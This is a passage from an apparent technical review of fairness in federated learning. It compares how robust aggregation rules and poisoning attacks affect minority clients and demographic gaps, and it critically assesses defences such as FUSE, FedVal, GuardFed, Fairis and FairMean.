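Compared with training alone, FedAvg widened the gap between men and women on the income task and narrowed the gaps on the other two tasks. Chang and Shokri argue that federated learning adds bias beyond what pooled training would produce. The income gap was indeed larger with FedAvg (0.198) than with pooled training (0.177), but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the pooled model. On the other two tasks, FedAvg was at least as fair as pooled training.

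The results for individual clients are more worrying. On the income task, clients whose own models were the most biased got a fairer model by joining, while the least biased clients got a less fair one. In a summary published under the same title, Chang (2023) describes the less biased clients as those with more data from the minority group. These clients can therefore end up with a less fair model by taking part, even when there is no attacker and no defence.

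Chang and Shokri traced the bias to the 104 parameters, out of 1,792, that connect directly to the person's sex. Shrinking these to a tenth of their size cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Whether a robust rule would help depends on whether most clients are fair or biased. Suppose five clients send values for a parameter that ties predicted income to sex. If four fair clients send 0 and one biased client sends 1, the mean is 0.2 and the median is 0, so the median removes the bias. If four biased clients send 1 and one fair client sends 0, the mean is 0.8 and the median is 1, so the median makes the model more biased than averaging does.

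All six robust methods in the comparison described earlier gave worse group fairness than averaging when there was no attacker. In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) compared averaging with several fairness-aware rules on ordinary heterogeneous data and found that none was consistently the fairest. Averaging can be unfair, but there is little reason to expect a standard defence to be fairer.

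### Attacks on fairness

An attacker can also make a model unfair on purpose. In the attack Rance and Svoboda tested, a malicious client pushes the shared model towards high accuracy on one part of the data and low accuracy on the rest. Plain averaging does little to stop this. *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance and Svoboda, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a test with one attacker among 30 clients training an image classifier. Accuracy on the eight classes the attacker neglected fell from 86% to 0.1%, even though the attack began only after 80 rounds of honest training.

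The later paper tested the attack with and without defences, with one attacker among ten clients. In the census task, the attacker tried to lower accuracy for women. The second column below shows how much each defence widened the accuracy gap by itself, and the third shows how much the attack then added, both in percentage points:

| Rule | Added by defence | Added by attack | Sum | Accuracy under attack |
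|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 81.6% |
| Krum | 0.5 | −1.7 | −1.2 | 84.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 84.8% |
| Weak differential privacy | 51.7 | 2.2 | 53.9 | 76.4% |

(The sums assume that both columns compare the same two groups, which the paper doesn't make explicit.)

With Krum or the trimmed mean, the harm from the defence was tiny compared with the harm it prevented. Weak differential privacy left the gap as wide as an undefended attack did, even when there was no attacker. Its accuracy in the clean run was 75.7%. Roughly three quarters of the people in this dataset have a low income, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would score about the same. The noise may therefore have nearly stopped the model from telling low earners from high earners. That would be as much a failure of the chosen settings as unfairness to a minority, although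 Rance and Svoboda searched widely for better settings.

The 53-point figure probably describes a smaller group than all women, perhaps women with high incomes. Women make up about a third of the records, and overall accuracy fell by only 3 points. For the gap between women and men to widen by 53 points, accuracy for men would have had to rise by about 14 points, which is hard to believe.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack widened the gap by 85.2 points with no defence and by 6.3 points with either Krum or the trimmed mean. But overall accuracy still fell from about 92% to about 63% under both defences, so they evened out the damage without preventing it. Weak differential privacy gave no protection here, with a gap of 85.3 points.

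These experiments favour the defences in two ways. Rance and Svoboda divided the data at random, so there were no real minority clients for a defence to exclude, and the small drops of 0.5 and 2.0 points might be much larger where such clients exist. Random division also helps the attacker, who has to predict what the honest clients will send. When Rance and Svoboda gave clients different mixtures of classes, the undefended attack became weaker, though it still worked.

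### Attacks that keep accuracy normal

The CIFAR-10 attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 18%, so an operator who tested the model would notice at once. Other attackers try to widen the gap between demographic groups while keeping accuracy normal and their own updates close to honest ones. A rule that flags distant updates would therefore catch few of theirs.

*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) describes an attack that changes only parts of the model that matter little for the favoured group. On photographs of celebrities, the attack raised the difference in true positive rates between men and women from 0.23 to 0.41, while accuracy fell only from 91% to 88%. Krum sometimes rejected the malicious updates, but the gap stayed above 0.3 in most cases. A defence that limits the size of updates left it above 0.35. It is unclear how many malicious clients the attack used, because the paper's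 main table gives a 10% chance that a participating client is malicious, while the text gives the same result for 30%.

Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, had the attacker train for accuracy and unfairness at the same time. With ten clients predicting income, the demographic parity gap was:

| Rule | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
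|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.432 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 |

The gap grew under every rule, so no defence fully stopped the attack. But with two attackers, the gap grew by 0.127 under FedAvg and only 0.038 under the median. The median was slightly less fair than FedAvg in the clean run but clearly fairer under attack. FairTrade, which builds fairness into each client's own training, did far better than any of the robust rules.

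Kasyap and colleagues report that the attack can increase bias by 90%, but the absolute increase was small. The figure comes from a test with FairTrade on another dataset, where the gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010, and they divided the increase by the final value rather than the starting one. In a different test, they split the data among clients by a personal attribute instead of at random. Two attackers then pushed the gap above 0.94 under every robust rule, but accuracy fell to about 50%, so this version of the attack would be easy to notice.

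Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, combined an attack on fairness with an attack on accuracy. Their models predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and a fifth of the clients were malicious. In the fairness attack, these clients swapped the group labels in their own data. In the combined attack, some did this while others tried to ruin the model. The table gives the difference in true positive rates between African-American defendants and others, with accuracy in brackets:

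| Rule | No attack | Fairness attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.152 (65.5%) | 0.409 (64.9%) | 0.034 (54.6%) |
| Median | 0.194 (65.7%) | 0.139 (65.4%) | 0.258 (65.3%) |

FedAvg looks fairest under the combined attack only because the model barely worked for any client. Li and colleagues disregard fairness scores on this task when accuracy is below 60%. With the median, the model still worked and its accuracy hardly changed, but the gap grew by 0.064.

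The median was also fairer under the simple fairness attack than with no attack, which suggests that differences of about 0.05 could be noise. The paper used a Dirichlet split with α = 5, which spreads each class over the equivalent of about 84 of the 100 clients, although it calls this split highly heterogeneous. A client with truly rare data might fare worse under the median than these figures suggest.

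### Selfish clients

Some clients may distort the model without wanting to hurt anyone. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls a client selfish if it exaggerates its update to pull the shared model towards its own data. The paper points out that healthcare providers with rare data could be tempted to do this. A selfish client may therefore be a minority client that is unhappy with the model it would otherwise get.

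Suppose a parameter value of 0 is best for nine clients and a value of 1 is best for the tenth, and each client's loss is the squared distance from its best value. If every client is honest, averaging gives 0.1, so the tenth client's loss is 0.81 and the others' losses are 0.01 each. If the tenth client exaggerates until the average is 0.5, its loss falls to 0.25, but each of the other clients' losses rises to 0.25, and the total loss rises from 0.9 to 2.5. The median is 0 in both cases. Using it protects the other nine clients from the exaggeration, but raises the tenth client's loss to 1 even if it is honest.

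Augello and colleagues tested selfish clients on photographs and on activity recognition from movement data, with 50 clients that each held only two classes. A selfish client raised accuracy on its own data by up to 39%, and the variance in accuracy between clients more than quadrupled. When 15 clients were selfish, they mostly cancelled one another out, and all clients did worse, including the selfish ones. With identically distributed data, the same model suits all clients, so none gains from being selfish.

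A variant of q-FFL, which gives badly served clients more weight, did not remove the problem. With a single selfish client, its results were much the same as FedAvg's. The median was also a poor choice because, on this very uneven data, it was less accurate than most of the alternatives even when no client was selfish.

Rejecting selfish clients would make the model worse for people like those in their data. The proposed defence, FairRFL, looks for updates that are much longer than the median length and mixes each with the median update until its length is normal. In the experiments, this kept accuracy similar for selfish and normal clients. FairRFL caught every selfish client at the chosen threshold but also flagged some honest ones. Length is an imperfect signal because, as Sun and colleagues note, q-FFL also enlarges the updates of honest clients with high loss.

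### How likely are these attacks?

The reasons to expect attacks on fairness come from motives and simulations, not recorded incidents. Rance and Svoboda imagine drug companies training a shared model to predict how molecules interact, where one company could make the model worse on its competitors' drugs. Meerza and Liu suggest that attackers might steer product recommendations towards certain sellers, skew loan decisions, or discredit a model used in criminal justice. An attacker may need to control only one client, and can do so by joining the training or by infecting someone else's device.

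There are also reasons to expect few such attacks. An attacker who only wants a model that works well on its own data can train one locally, as Rance and Svoboda acknowledge in the earlier version of their paper, so the attack makes sense only for a client that benefits from harming the others. If the others find out, the collaboration may end. A hospital in a group of six is known to the other members and probably bound by a contract, so it would be taking a large risk for a small gain.

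*FedThief* (2025) notes that ordinary sabotage uses the attacker's computing and communication resources and usually leaves the attacker with a worse model too. But it also describes an attack in which the attacker sends false updates while keeping a good model for itself, which removes one deterrent, at least for a competitor.

The simulations also make attacks look easier than they may be. Rance and Svoboda's attacker controlled a tenth of the clients and took part in every round, which most phones don't do. In a phone network with millions of users, a tenth would be hundreds of thousands of phones. An attacker with fewer phones couldn't compensate by sending enormous updates if the attack depends on staying close to honest ones.

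Selfishness seems more likely than deliberate unfairness, because the client gains directly and may not think of what it is doing as an attack. Faults are even more likely, since they need no motive. A hospital that loads its data with the labels reversed can do much the same damage as an attacker, and a robust rule may protect the other clients from that too.

### When is a defence worth its cost?

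Suppose a defence costs a minority client c points of accuracy when there is no attack and saves it g points when there is one. If the probability of an attack is p, the defence is better on average when

p > c / (c + g)

In the earlier four-run example, c was 8 and g was 10, so the defence would be worthwhile only if an attack were at least 44% likely.

The same calculation works for a fairness gap, if c is how much the defence widens the gap without an attack and g is how much narrower the gap is with the defence during one. Here are the thresholds for several of the experiments, including Malkani's skin images, where the measure is accuracy at the worst honest centre:

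| Experiment | Defence | Cost without attack | Benefit under attack | Attack probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rance and Svoboda, census | Krum | 0.5 | 54.6 | 1% |
| Rance and Svoboda, census | Trimmed mean | 2.0 | 49.7 | 4% |
| Rance and Svoboda, census | Weak differential privacy | 51.7 | −0.5 | Never worthwhile |
| *GuardFed*, fairness attack | Median | 4.2 | 27.0 | 13% |
| Kasyap and colleagues, two attackers | Median | 1.6 | 7.3 | 18% |
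| Malkani, skin images | Centred clipping | 0.2 | 6.6 | 3% |
| Malkani, skin images | Median | 6.5 | 0.7 | 90% |

These thresholds are rough, because several of the differences behind them are no larger than the noise. Only the last two rows measure harm to clients with naturally different data; the others measure gaps between groups of people. Still, a range from 1% to 90% is too wide to come from noise alone. On the skin images, the worst-served centre can expect to do better with centred clipping than with no defence if there is even a small chance of an attack, but with the median only if an attack is almost certain.

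The benefit of a defence also depends on the attack. It would be about zero for centred clipping against the two colluding attackers in *FedSECA*, and negative for the median against the "a little is enough" attack on Malkani's heart data.

The table may overstate the benefit of a defence against crude attacks. If a model suddenly drops to 18% accuracy, an operator can discard it, find the client responsible and start again from an earlier version, so the minority client loses time but isn't left with a bad model. This is easier with six hospitals than with a million phones, and it doesn't work against an attack that leaves overall accuracy normal.

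A minority client therefore has good reason to prefer a mild defence over none when outsiders can join, members compete, or faulty data are common. In a small group of trusted hospitals with very different patients, a severe rule such as Krum or an equally weighted median could easily harm a minority client more than the attacks would.

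## Can a defence be changed to spare honest minority clients?

A server that sees only the clients' updates can't always tell an honest minority client from an attacker, as the OR example showed. Most proposed remedies therefore give the server more information, such as the clients' demographic attributes, a few labelled examples or a fairness score from each client. Others change how clients train, so that a client can get a good model even if it has little influence on the shared one.

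### Rejecting only isolated updates

If several clients send similar unusual updates, they may belong to the same minority. Khandpur Singh and colleagues proposed three defences based on this idea.

The first groups clients by attributes they declare. Each minority client publishes attributes such as sex, age or ethnicity, and an algorithm sorts the clients into groups of at least k with similar attributes. In each group, the server averages the updates and measures every client's distance from that average. It accepts an update only if the distance lies between

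Q₁ − 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁) and Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the distances in that group. The baseline defence applies the same test to all clients at once.

The other two methods use only the updates. The first fits a Gaussian mixture (several overlapping bell curves) to them and rejects any update that is very unlikely under the mixture. The second, DBSCAN, accepts an update if it has enough others within a set radius, or if it lies within that radius of one that does.

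The researchers tested these methods on three datasets, each with one attacker that flipped labels. For the income data, 30 clients held records of non-Black people, 19 held records of Black people and one was malicious. The athlete data had the 60 majority and 29 minority clients described earlier. In the bank data, which predict whether a customer will open a term deposit, the minority was 19 clients with records of divorced people. Over 100 rounds, the defences wrongly rejected this many minority updates:

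| Data | Minority updates sent | Baseline | Declared attributes | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,900 | 183 (9.6%) | 102 (5.4%) | 131 (6.9%) | 126 (6.6%) |
| Athletes | 2,900 | 385 (13.3%) | 213 (7.3%) | 227 (7.8%) | 234 (8.1%) |
| Bank | 1,900 | 271 (14.3%) | 158 (8.3%) | 172 (9.1%) | 164 (8.6%) |

Declared attributes cut false exclusions by 42% to 45%, and the other methods cut them by 28% to 41%. But the paper doesn't report how often each method rejected the attacker, so some of the improvement may come from a more lenient filter.

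The first method gave the best accuracy with k = 3, where nearly every group has exactly three clients, but its quartile test can't reject anyone in a group of three. Suppose two clients send 0 and an attacker sends 300. The average is 100, so the distances from it are 100, 100 and 200. The quartiles of those distances are 100 and 150, so the upper limit is 150 + 1.5 × 50 = 225, and the server accepts the attacker. If the attacker sends a larger value, the limit rises in proportion and the server still accepts it.

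The data also raise doubts. Nineteen clients with 1,500 records each need 28,500 records, but the income dataset contains only 4,228 Black people. Each person's record must therefore appear almost seven times on average, which would make the minority clients more alike than real ones and easier to group. The repetition may also have put test records into other clients' training data. That could explain why accuracy for Black people was 98% with the first method but only 87% with a model trained on the pooled data.

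The paper leaves collusion to future work, and colluding attackers could use the grouping to protect themselves. If DBSCAN requires five similar updates, five attackers who send the same false update will all be accepted, while four honest minority hospitals may not be. Three attackers who declare the same invented attributes can form their own group. Khandpur Singh and colleagues recommend making k large enough that k clients are unlikely to collude, but a larger k forces small minorities into groups with clients unlike themselves. FoolsGold would resist these attackers because it treats similar clients as suspicious.

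### Averaging before filtering

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) showed that the median and Krum can fail when clients' data differ, even without attackers. To fix this, they shuffle the clients in each round, divide them into small buckets, average the updates in each bucket, and apply the robust rule to those averages.

This works well when disagreement is widespread. In the earlier example, where each client sends +1 or −1 with equal probability, about a quarter of random buckets of two average −1, half average 0 and a quarter average +1. With many clients, the median of these averages is almost certainly 0, the true average.

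Bucketing does much less for a single atypical client. Suppose six clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, and the shuffle pairs 4.0 with 1.0. The bucket averages might be 0.95, 1.05 and 2.5, with a median of 1.05. The median would be the same if the atypical client had sent 400, and the client paired with it loses influence too. *Fixing by Mixing* averages each update with its nearest neighbours, which doesn't help this client either. If each client's value becomes the average of the five nearest values, including its own, the atypical client's becomes 1.62 and all the others become 1.0, so the median is 1.0.

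Bucketing also needs more clients, because one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. With buckets of two, two attackers among ten clients (20%) may spoil two of the five buckets (40%). Four hospitals would produce only two bucket averages, whose median equals their mean, so taking the median offers no protection. Krum needs at least five inputs to withstand one attacker, which means ten hospitals at this bucket size.

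### Testing updates on the server's own examples

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, give the server a small set of labelled examples. The server tests each client's model on them and gives client d the score

S(d) = Σₖ [ max(1, (L̄ₖ / L̄)^s₂) · s₁ (L̄ₖ − Lₖ,d) / MADₖ + C s₁ ]

The sum runs over the classes. Lₖ,d is the loss of client d's model on class k, L̄ₖ is the average loss on that class, and L̄ is the average over all classes. MADₖ measures how spread out the losses are, and s₁, s₂ and C are settings. A client's score rises for each class on which its model beats the average, and more so for classes the models handle badly. If the loss on a class is twice the overall average and s₂ is 3, the first factor is 2³ = 8. The server then weights the updates by these scores.

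In one test, two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were missing from 70% of clients. Accuracy on those classes was close to zero under most rules, but FedVal learned them. On handwriting from 3,597 people, accuracy on the underrepresented lowercase letters was 53% under FedVal, compared with 32% under FedAvg. On census data, the true positive rate for underrepresented groups rose from 19% to 50%, after the researchers added each group's rate to the score.

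Most of the other robust rules were also less biased than FedAvg on the handwriting data, so discarding updates doesn't always make a model less fair. But Valadi and colleagues ran these fairness tests without attackers, so it remains unclear how well FedVal serves rare classes during an attack. In separate robustness tests, the model still learned when 80% of clients were malicious.

Ten examples per class were enough to stop the attacks, but a sample that small may include no examples of a minority within a class. If the server's ten airplane photographs include no WOW planes, a client that trains the model to recognise WOW planes will get no credit for it. Collusion is another weakness, because one attacker can submit a very bad model that raises the average loss and makes other attackers' models look good by comparison. Valadi and colleagues consider this mostly irrelevant to classification,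 where they say losses are limited, but cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit unless the software imposes one.

Rance and Svoboda tried a more direct approach, a fairness filter that rejects any update that makes the model less fair. On XOR, a logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, the filter rejected an honest client, and accuracy on that client's data fell from 100% to 75%.

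A useful update can widen the accuracy gap between clients at first. Suppose a model is 50% accurate for every client, and one client's update raises accuracy on its own data to 70% without changing it for the others. The gap has grown from 0 to 20 points, so a strict fairness filter would reject the update.

### Checking whether an update fits the classes

Sun and colleagues designed FUSE for q-FFL, a method meant to help high-loss clients. In q-FFL, a filter based on update length tends to reject those clients.

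FUSE gives the server 20 labelled examples of each class, which the server uses to compute the direction in which each class would push the model. For each client's update, the server then finds the combination of these directions, with non-negative coefficients, that matches it best. It first rejects updates whose coefficients add up to far more than the median client's, then uses any remaining rejections on the updates with the worst match.

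Suppose two classes push the model in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An honest client that has only the second class and a high loss might send (0, 3). This fits perfectly, because it is three times the second direction. An attacker's update of (−1, 0) fits very badly, because adding non-negative multiples of the two directions can't give a negative coordinate. But if an attacker sends (0, 3), its update is identical to the honest client's.

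Sun and colleagues compared FUSE with H-nobs, a defence that filters updates by length. The table shows the share of updates each method rejected, pooled across seven attacks. High-loss honest updates are the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss.

| Data | High-loss honest updates, H-nobs | High-loss honest updates, FUSE | Malicious updates, H-nobs | Malicious updates, FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
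| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 63.3% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 35.7% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 96.1% |
| Letters and digits | 24.0% | 0.0% | 66.1% | 99.8% |
| News articles | 22.2% | 9.7% | 68.6% | 85.7% |

Under each method's worst attack on CIFAR-10, FUSE also gave the worst-served tenth of clients the highest accuracy, at 63.6%, compared with 30.5% for FLTrust, the next best.

The average for news articles obscures FUSE's failure against one attack. FUSE caught every malicious update in six of the seven attacks but none in the "a little is enough" attack. Because it had to reject four updates per round, it rejected those of four of the ten honest clients instead. Most of the rejected honest updates came from high-loss clients, which lost 68% of their updates.

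FUSE also assumes that examples of the same class look alike at every client. This is true when researchers divide one dataset by class, but hospitals with different scanners can produce different images of the same disease. An honest update from a hospital with an unusual scanner may not fit any combination of the server's classes.

### Scoring each client's effect on fairness

GuardFed, the defence that Li and colleagues proposed against combined attacks on fairness and accuracy, also uses trusted data. The server holds 1% of the training data and generates synthetic records amounting to another 4%. On these records, it trains a reference model that gives extra weight to underrepresented combinations of group and outcome. Each client's trust score is

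trust = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀)) · e^(−τ · gap)

where Δ₀ is the reference model's update, gap is the difference in true positive rates between groups under the client's model, and τ sets how heavily the score penalises unfairness. The server averages the updates that score above a threshold.

On the reoffending data, GuardFed's gap between African-American defendants and others was 0.047 with no attack, 0.004 under the fairness attack and 0.055 under the combined attack, while its accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%. The gap under the median was at least four times as large in each case. Trusted data alone was not enough to keep the gap small on the income data, where FLTrust, which also trains a reference model, had a gap of 0.248 with no attack, compared with 0.055 for FedAvg and 0.033 for GuardFed.

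However, GuardFed protects groups of people, possibly by excluding honest clients. Suppose two hospitals' updates both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the reference, and τ is 5. If one hospital's model has a gap of 0.1, its trust score is 0.36, but if the other treats very few patients from one group and its model has a gap of 0.6, its score is only 0.03. The paper doesn't report how many honest clients the threshold excluded. The synthetic records also can't reproduce a group that is missing from the 1% of the data the generator learns from.

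Fairis, by Trivedi and colleagues, needs no server data. Each client measures the gap between groups on its own data, reports it as Fₖ, and receives the weight

wₖ = (η − Fₖ) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ)

where η is slightly greater than 1, so every client keeps some weight. With η = 1.01 and gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the weights are 41%, 41% and 18%. The third client loses almost half of its influence, whether it is an attacker or an honest client with a biased local model.

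Trivedi and colleagues tested attackers that made their models unfair while trying to stay accurate. On credit data from Taiwan, Fairis cut the weight of one such attacker by 41% compared with equal weighting, even though the attacker's accuracy had fallen by less than one point. On the income data, it gave milder attackers more than an equal share, up to 34.3% instead of 33.3%, because the honest clients' own models were so unfair that the attackers' models looked fair by comparison.

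All of this assumes that clients report their gaps honestly. If the third client in the example reported 0 instead of 0.6, its weight would rise to 36%, the largest of the three. Honest reports can also miss a gap that appears only when clients are combined. Suppose one client has 99 positive cases from group A and one from group B, and the shared model finds them all. Another client has one from A and 99 from B, and the model finds none. Each client reports a gap of 0, but across both clients the model finds 99% of the positive cases in group A and 1% in group B.

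### Limiting the extra weight for high loss

Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, keep plain averaging and put an upper limit on the extra weight that a client can gain from a high loss. A client with loss z multiplies its update by

a(z) = 1 + κ · z / (z + τ)

which never exceeds 1 + κ. With κ and τ both equal to 1, a loss of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1.33 and a loss of 8 gives 1.89. In the earlier six-client example, where the client at 4.0 had a loss of 8 and the others had losses of about 0.5, that client would get 22% of the total weight. Equal weighting gives it 17% and q-FFL gives it 76%.

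They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which had false labels. The attackers either chose wrong labels at random or swapped classes in fixed pairs. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-client accuracy, for honest clients only:

| Rule | No attack | Random labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 71.5 / 54.6 | 60.6 / 37.6 | 60.0 / 33.0 |
| q-FFL | 67.9 / 57.2 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 62.7 / 38.4 |
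| q-FFL with trimmed mean | 67.9 / 57.2 | 32.7 / 0.5 | 34.3 / 8.7 |
| H-nobs | 67.9 / 57.2 | 63.4 / 50.8 | 56.4 / 41.2 |
| FairMean | 70.2 / 55.9 | 61.5 / 52.0 | 61.4 / 51.0 |

The trimmed mean did far more harm than the attack it was supposed to stop, and left at least one honest client with a useless model. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found plain averaging can beat robust rules when attackers only falsify labels and clients' data differ greatly. FairMean led its closest rival by only 1.2 points for random labels, and led AdaFed, another fairness method, by only 0.4 points for swapped labels. The three rules based on q-FFL have identical scores without an attack, which suggests that the filters were switched off in those runs, so the table can't show how much harm the filters do when no one attacks.

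FairMean works only if attackers follow the protocol after falsifying their labels. It doesn't limit the length of an update, so an attacker who controls the client's software could ruin the model with one very large update.

*FedTilt* (2025) changes the objective in another way, using a tilted average of the losses:

(1/t) · log( (1/K) Σₖ e^(t Fₖ) )

A positive t gives clients with high loss more weight, and a negative t gives them less. In the same six-client example, the client with a loss of 8 gets about 30% of the weight if t = 0.1 and 9% if t = −0.1. FedTilt applies tilts both across clients and across the classes within each client's data, and is meant to be fair at both levels and resist outliers. But a tilt depends only on the loss, so an honest client and an attacker with the same loss get the same weight.

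### Giving each client its own model

Ditto, which Li, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets clients keep personal models. Client k still helps to train the shared model w, but for its own use it trains a model v by minimising

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − w‖²

The second term pulls the personal model towards the shared one. With λ = 0, the client trains alone, and with a very large λ, it uses the shared model.

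Ditto doesn't restore a minority client's influence, but it may prevent the loss of influence from leading to worse service. Suppose a defence has set the shared value of a parameter to 1.0, and a client's own data point to 4.0. If the client's loss is half the squared distance from 4.0, its personal value is

v = (4 + λ) / (1 + λ)

This is 3.7 with λ = 0.1, 2.5 with λ = 1 and 1.3 with λ = 10. A small λ is best if 4.0 really suits the client's future patients, but a large λ is best if 4.0 was a fluke of a small sample and 1.2 would suit them better. A client needs spare data to find out which is true, and a hospital with 30 patients has little.

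With personal models, rare knowledge also stays with the client that has it. The client with the WOW planes could train a model that recognises them, but if the defence still excluded its updates, no other client would learn to. A new client with no data of its own would have to rely on the shared model.

### How demanding were the tests?

The most demanding test of a defence is an attacker who knows how it works. Few of these studies included one:

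| Method | Extra information or change | Attacks tested | Fairness measure | Attack designed against this defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khandpur Singh and colleagues | Declared attributes, or groups among the updates | One client with flipped labels | False exclusions, accuracy by group | No |
| Bucketing | None | Several, including attackers that copy an honest client | Overall accuracy only | Copying targets robust rules in general |
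| FedVal | Labelled examples at the server | Flipped labels, harmful updates | Accuracy by class, true positive rate by group | Partly: attackers scaled updates for maximum damage |
| FUSE | Labelled examples at the server | Seven kinds of false update | False exclusions, worst-served tenth | Yes |
| GuardFed | Records with group labels at the server | Swapped group labels, harmful updates, both | Gaps between groups | No |
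| Fairis | Each client's fairness score | Unfair but accurate models | Gaps between groups | No: it assumes honest scores |
| FairMean | Loss-based weights | Flipped labels | Variance and worst-client accuracy | No |
| FedTilt | Tilted losses | Outliers in the data | Spread across clients and classes | No |
| Ditto | Personal models | False labels, random updates, model replacement | Variance across honest clients | No |

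Sun and colleagues built an attack that stays within the combinations FUSE accepts. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%. In nearly all of their standard tests on the same data, accuracy stayed above 77%. A similar attack might reveal comparable weaknesses in the other methods.

Each remedy should also have to beat centred clipping, a milder standard rule that needs no labels or scores and barely reduced performance for the worst-served hospitals in Malkani's clean runs. None of these studies compares its method with centred clipping on data from real hospitals.

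### When the server can't see the updates

Many of these methods conflict with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates because they can reveal private data. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to send 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, and their secret numbers are 5 for the first pair, 2 for the first and third clients, and 9 for the second and third:

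| Client | True value | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | +5 + 2 | 8.0 |
| Second | 1.1 | −5 + 9 | 5.1 |
| Third | 4.0 | −2 − 9 | −7.0 |
| Total | 6.1 | 0 | 6.1 |

The server gets the correct total but can't identify the third client as the atypical one. It can't compute distances between updates, find clusters or test one client's update on trusted data. FedVal, FUSE, GuardFed and the clustering methods need individual updates, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

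FairMean is easier to combine with secure aggregation, because clients calculate their own multipliers and the server needs only the sum. Ditto can also use secure aggregation if the server trains the shared model by averaging. Fairis could work from the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the weights, although in its published form clients send their scores openly. Bucketing is a compromise in which the server sees each bucket's total and takes the median of the bucket averages. With buckets of two, though, each client's update is combined with only one other, so a malicious partner could recover it by subtracting its own update from the total.

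Moving the calculations to the clients makes it easier for them to lie. A client could multiply its update by 1,000 when FairMean allows at most 2, and the server would receive only an unusual total. Cryptographic proofs can enforce some rules without revealing an update, such as a limit on its length. Trivedi and colleagues suggest a similar proof that a client calculated its fairness score correctly, and point out that confirming the sender's identity isn't enough. But a valid proof would show only that the client did the calculation correctly on the data it used, not that the labels in those data were true.
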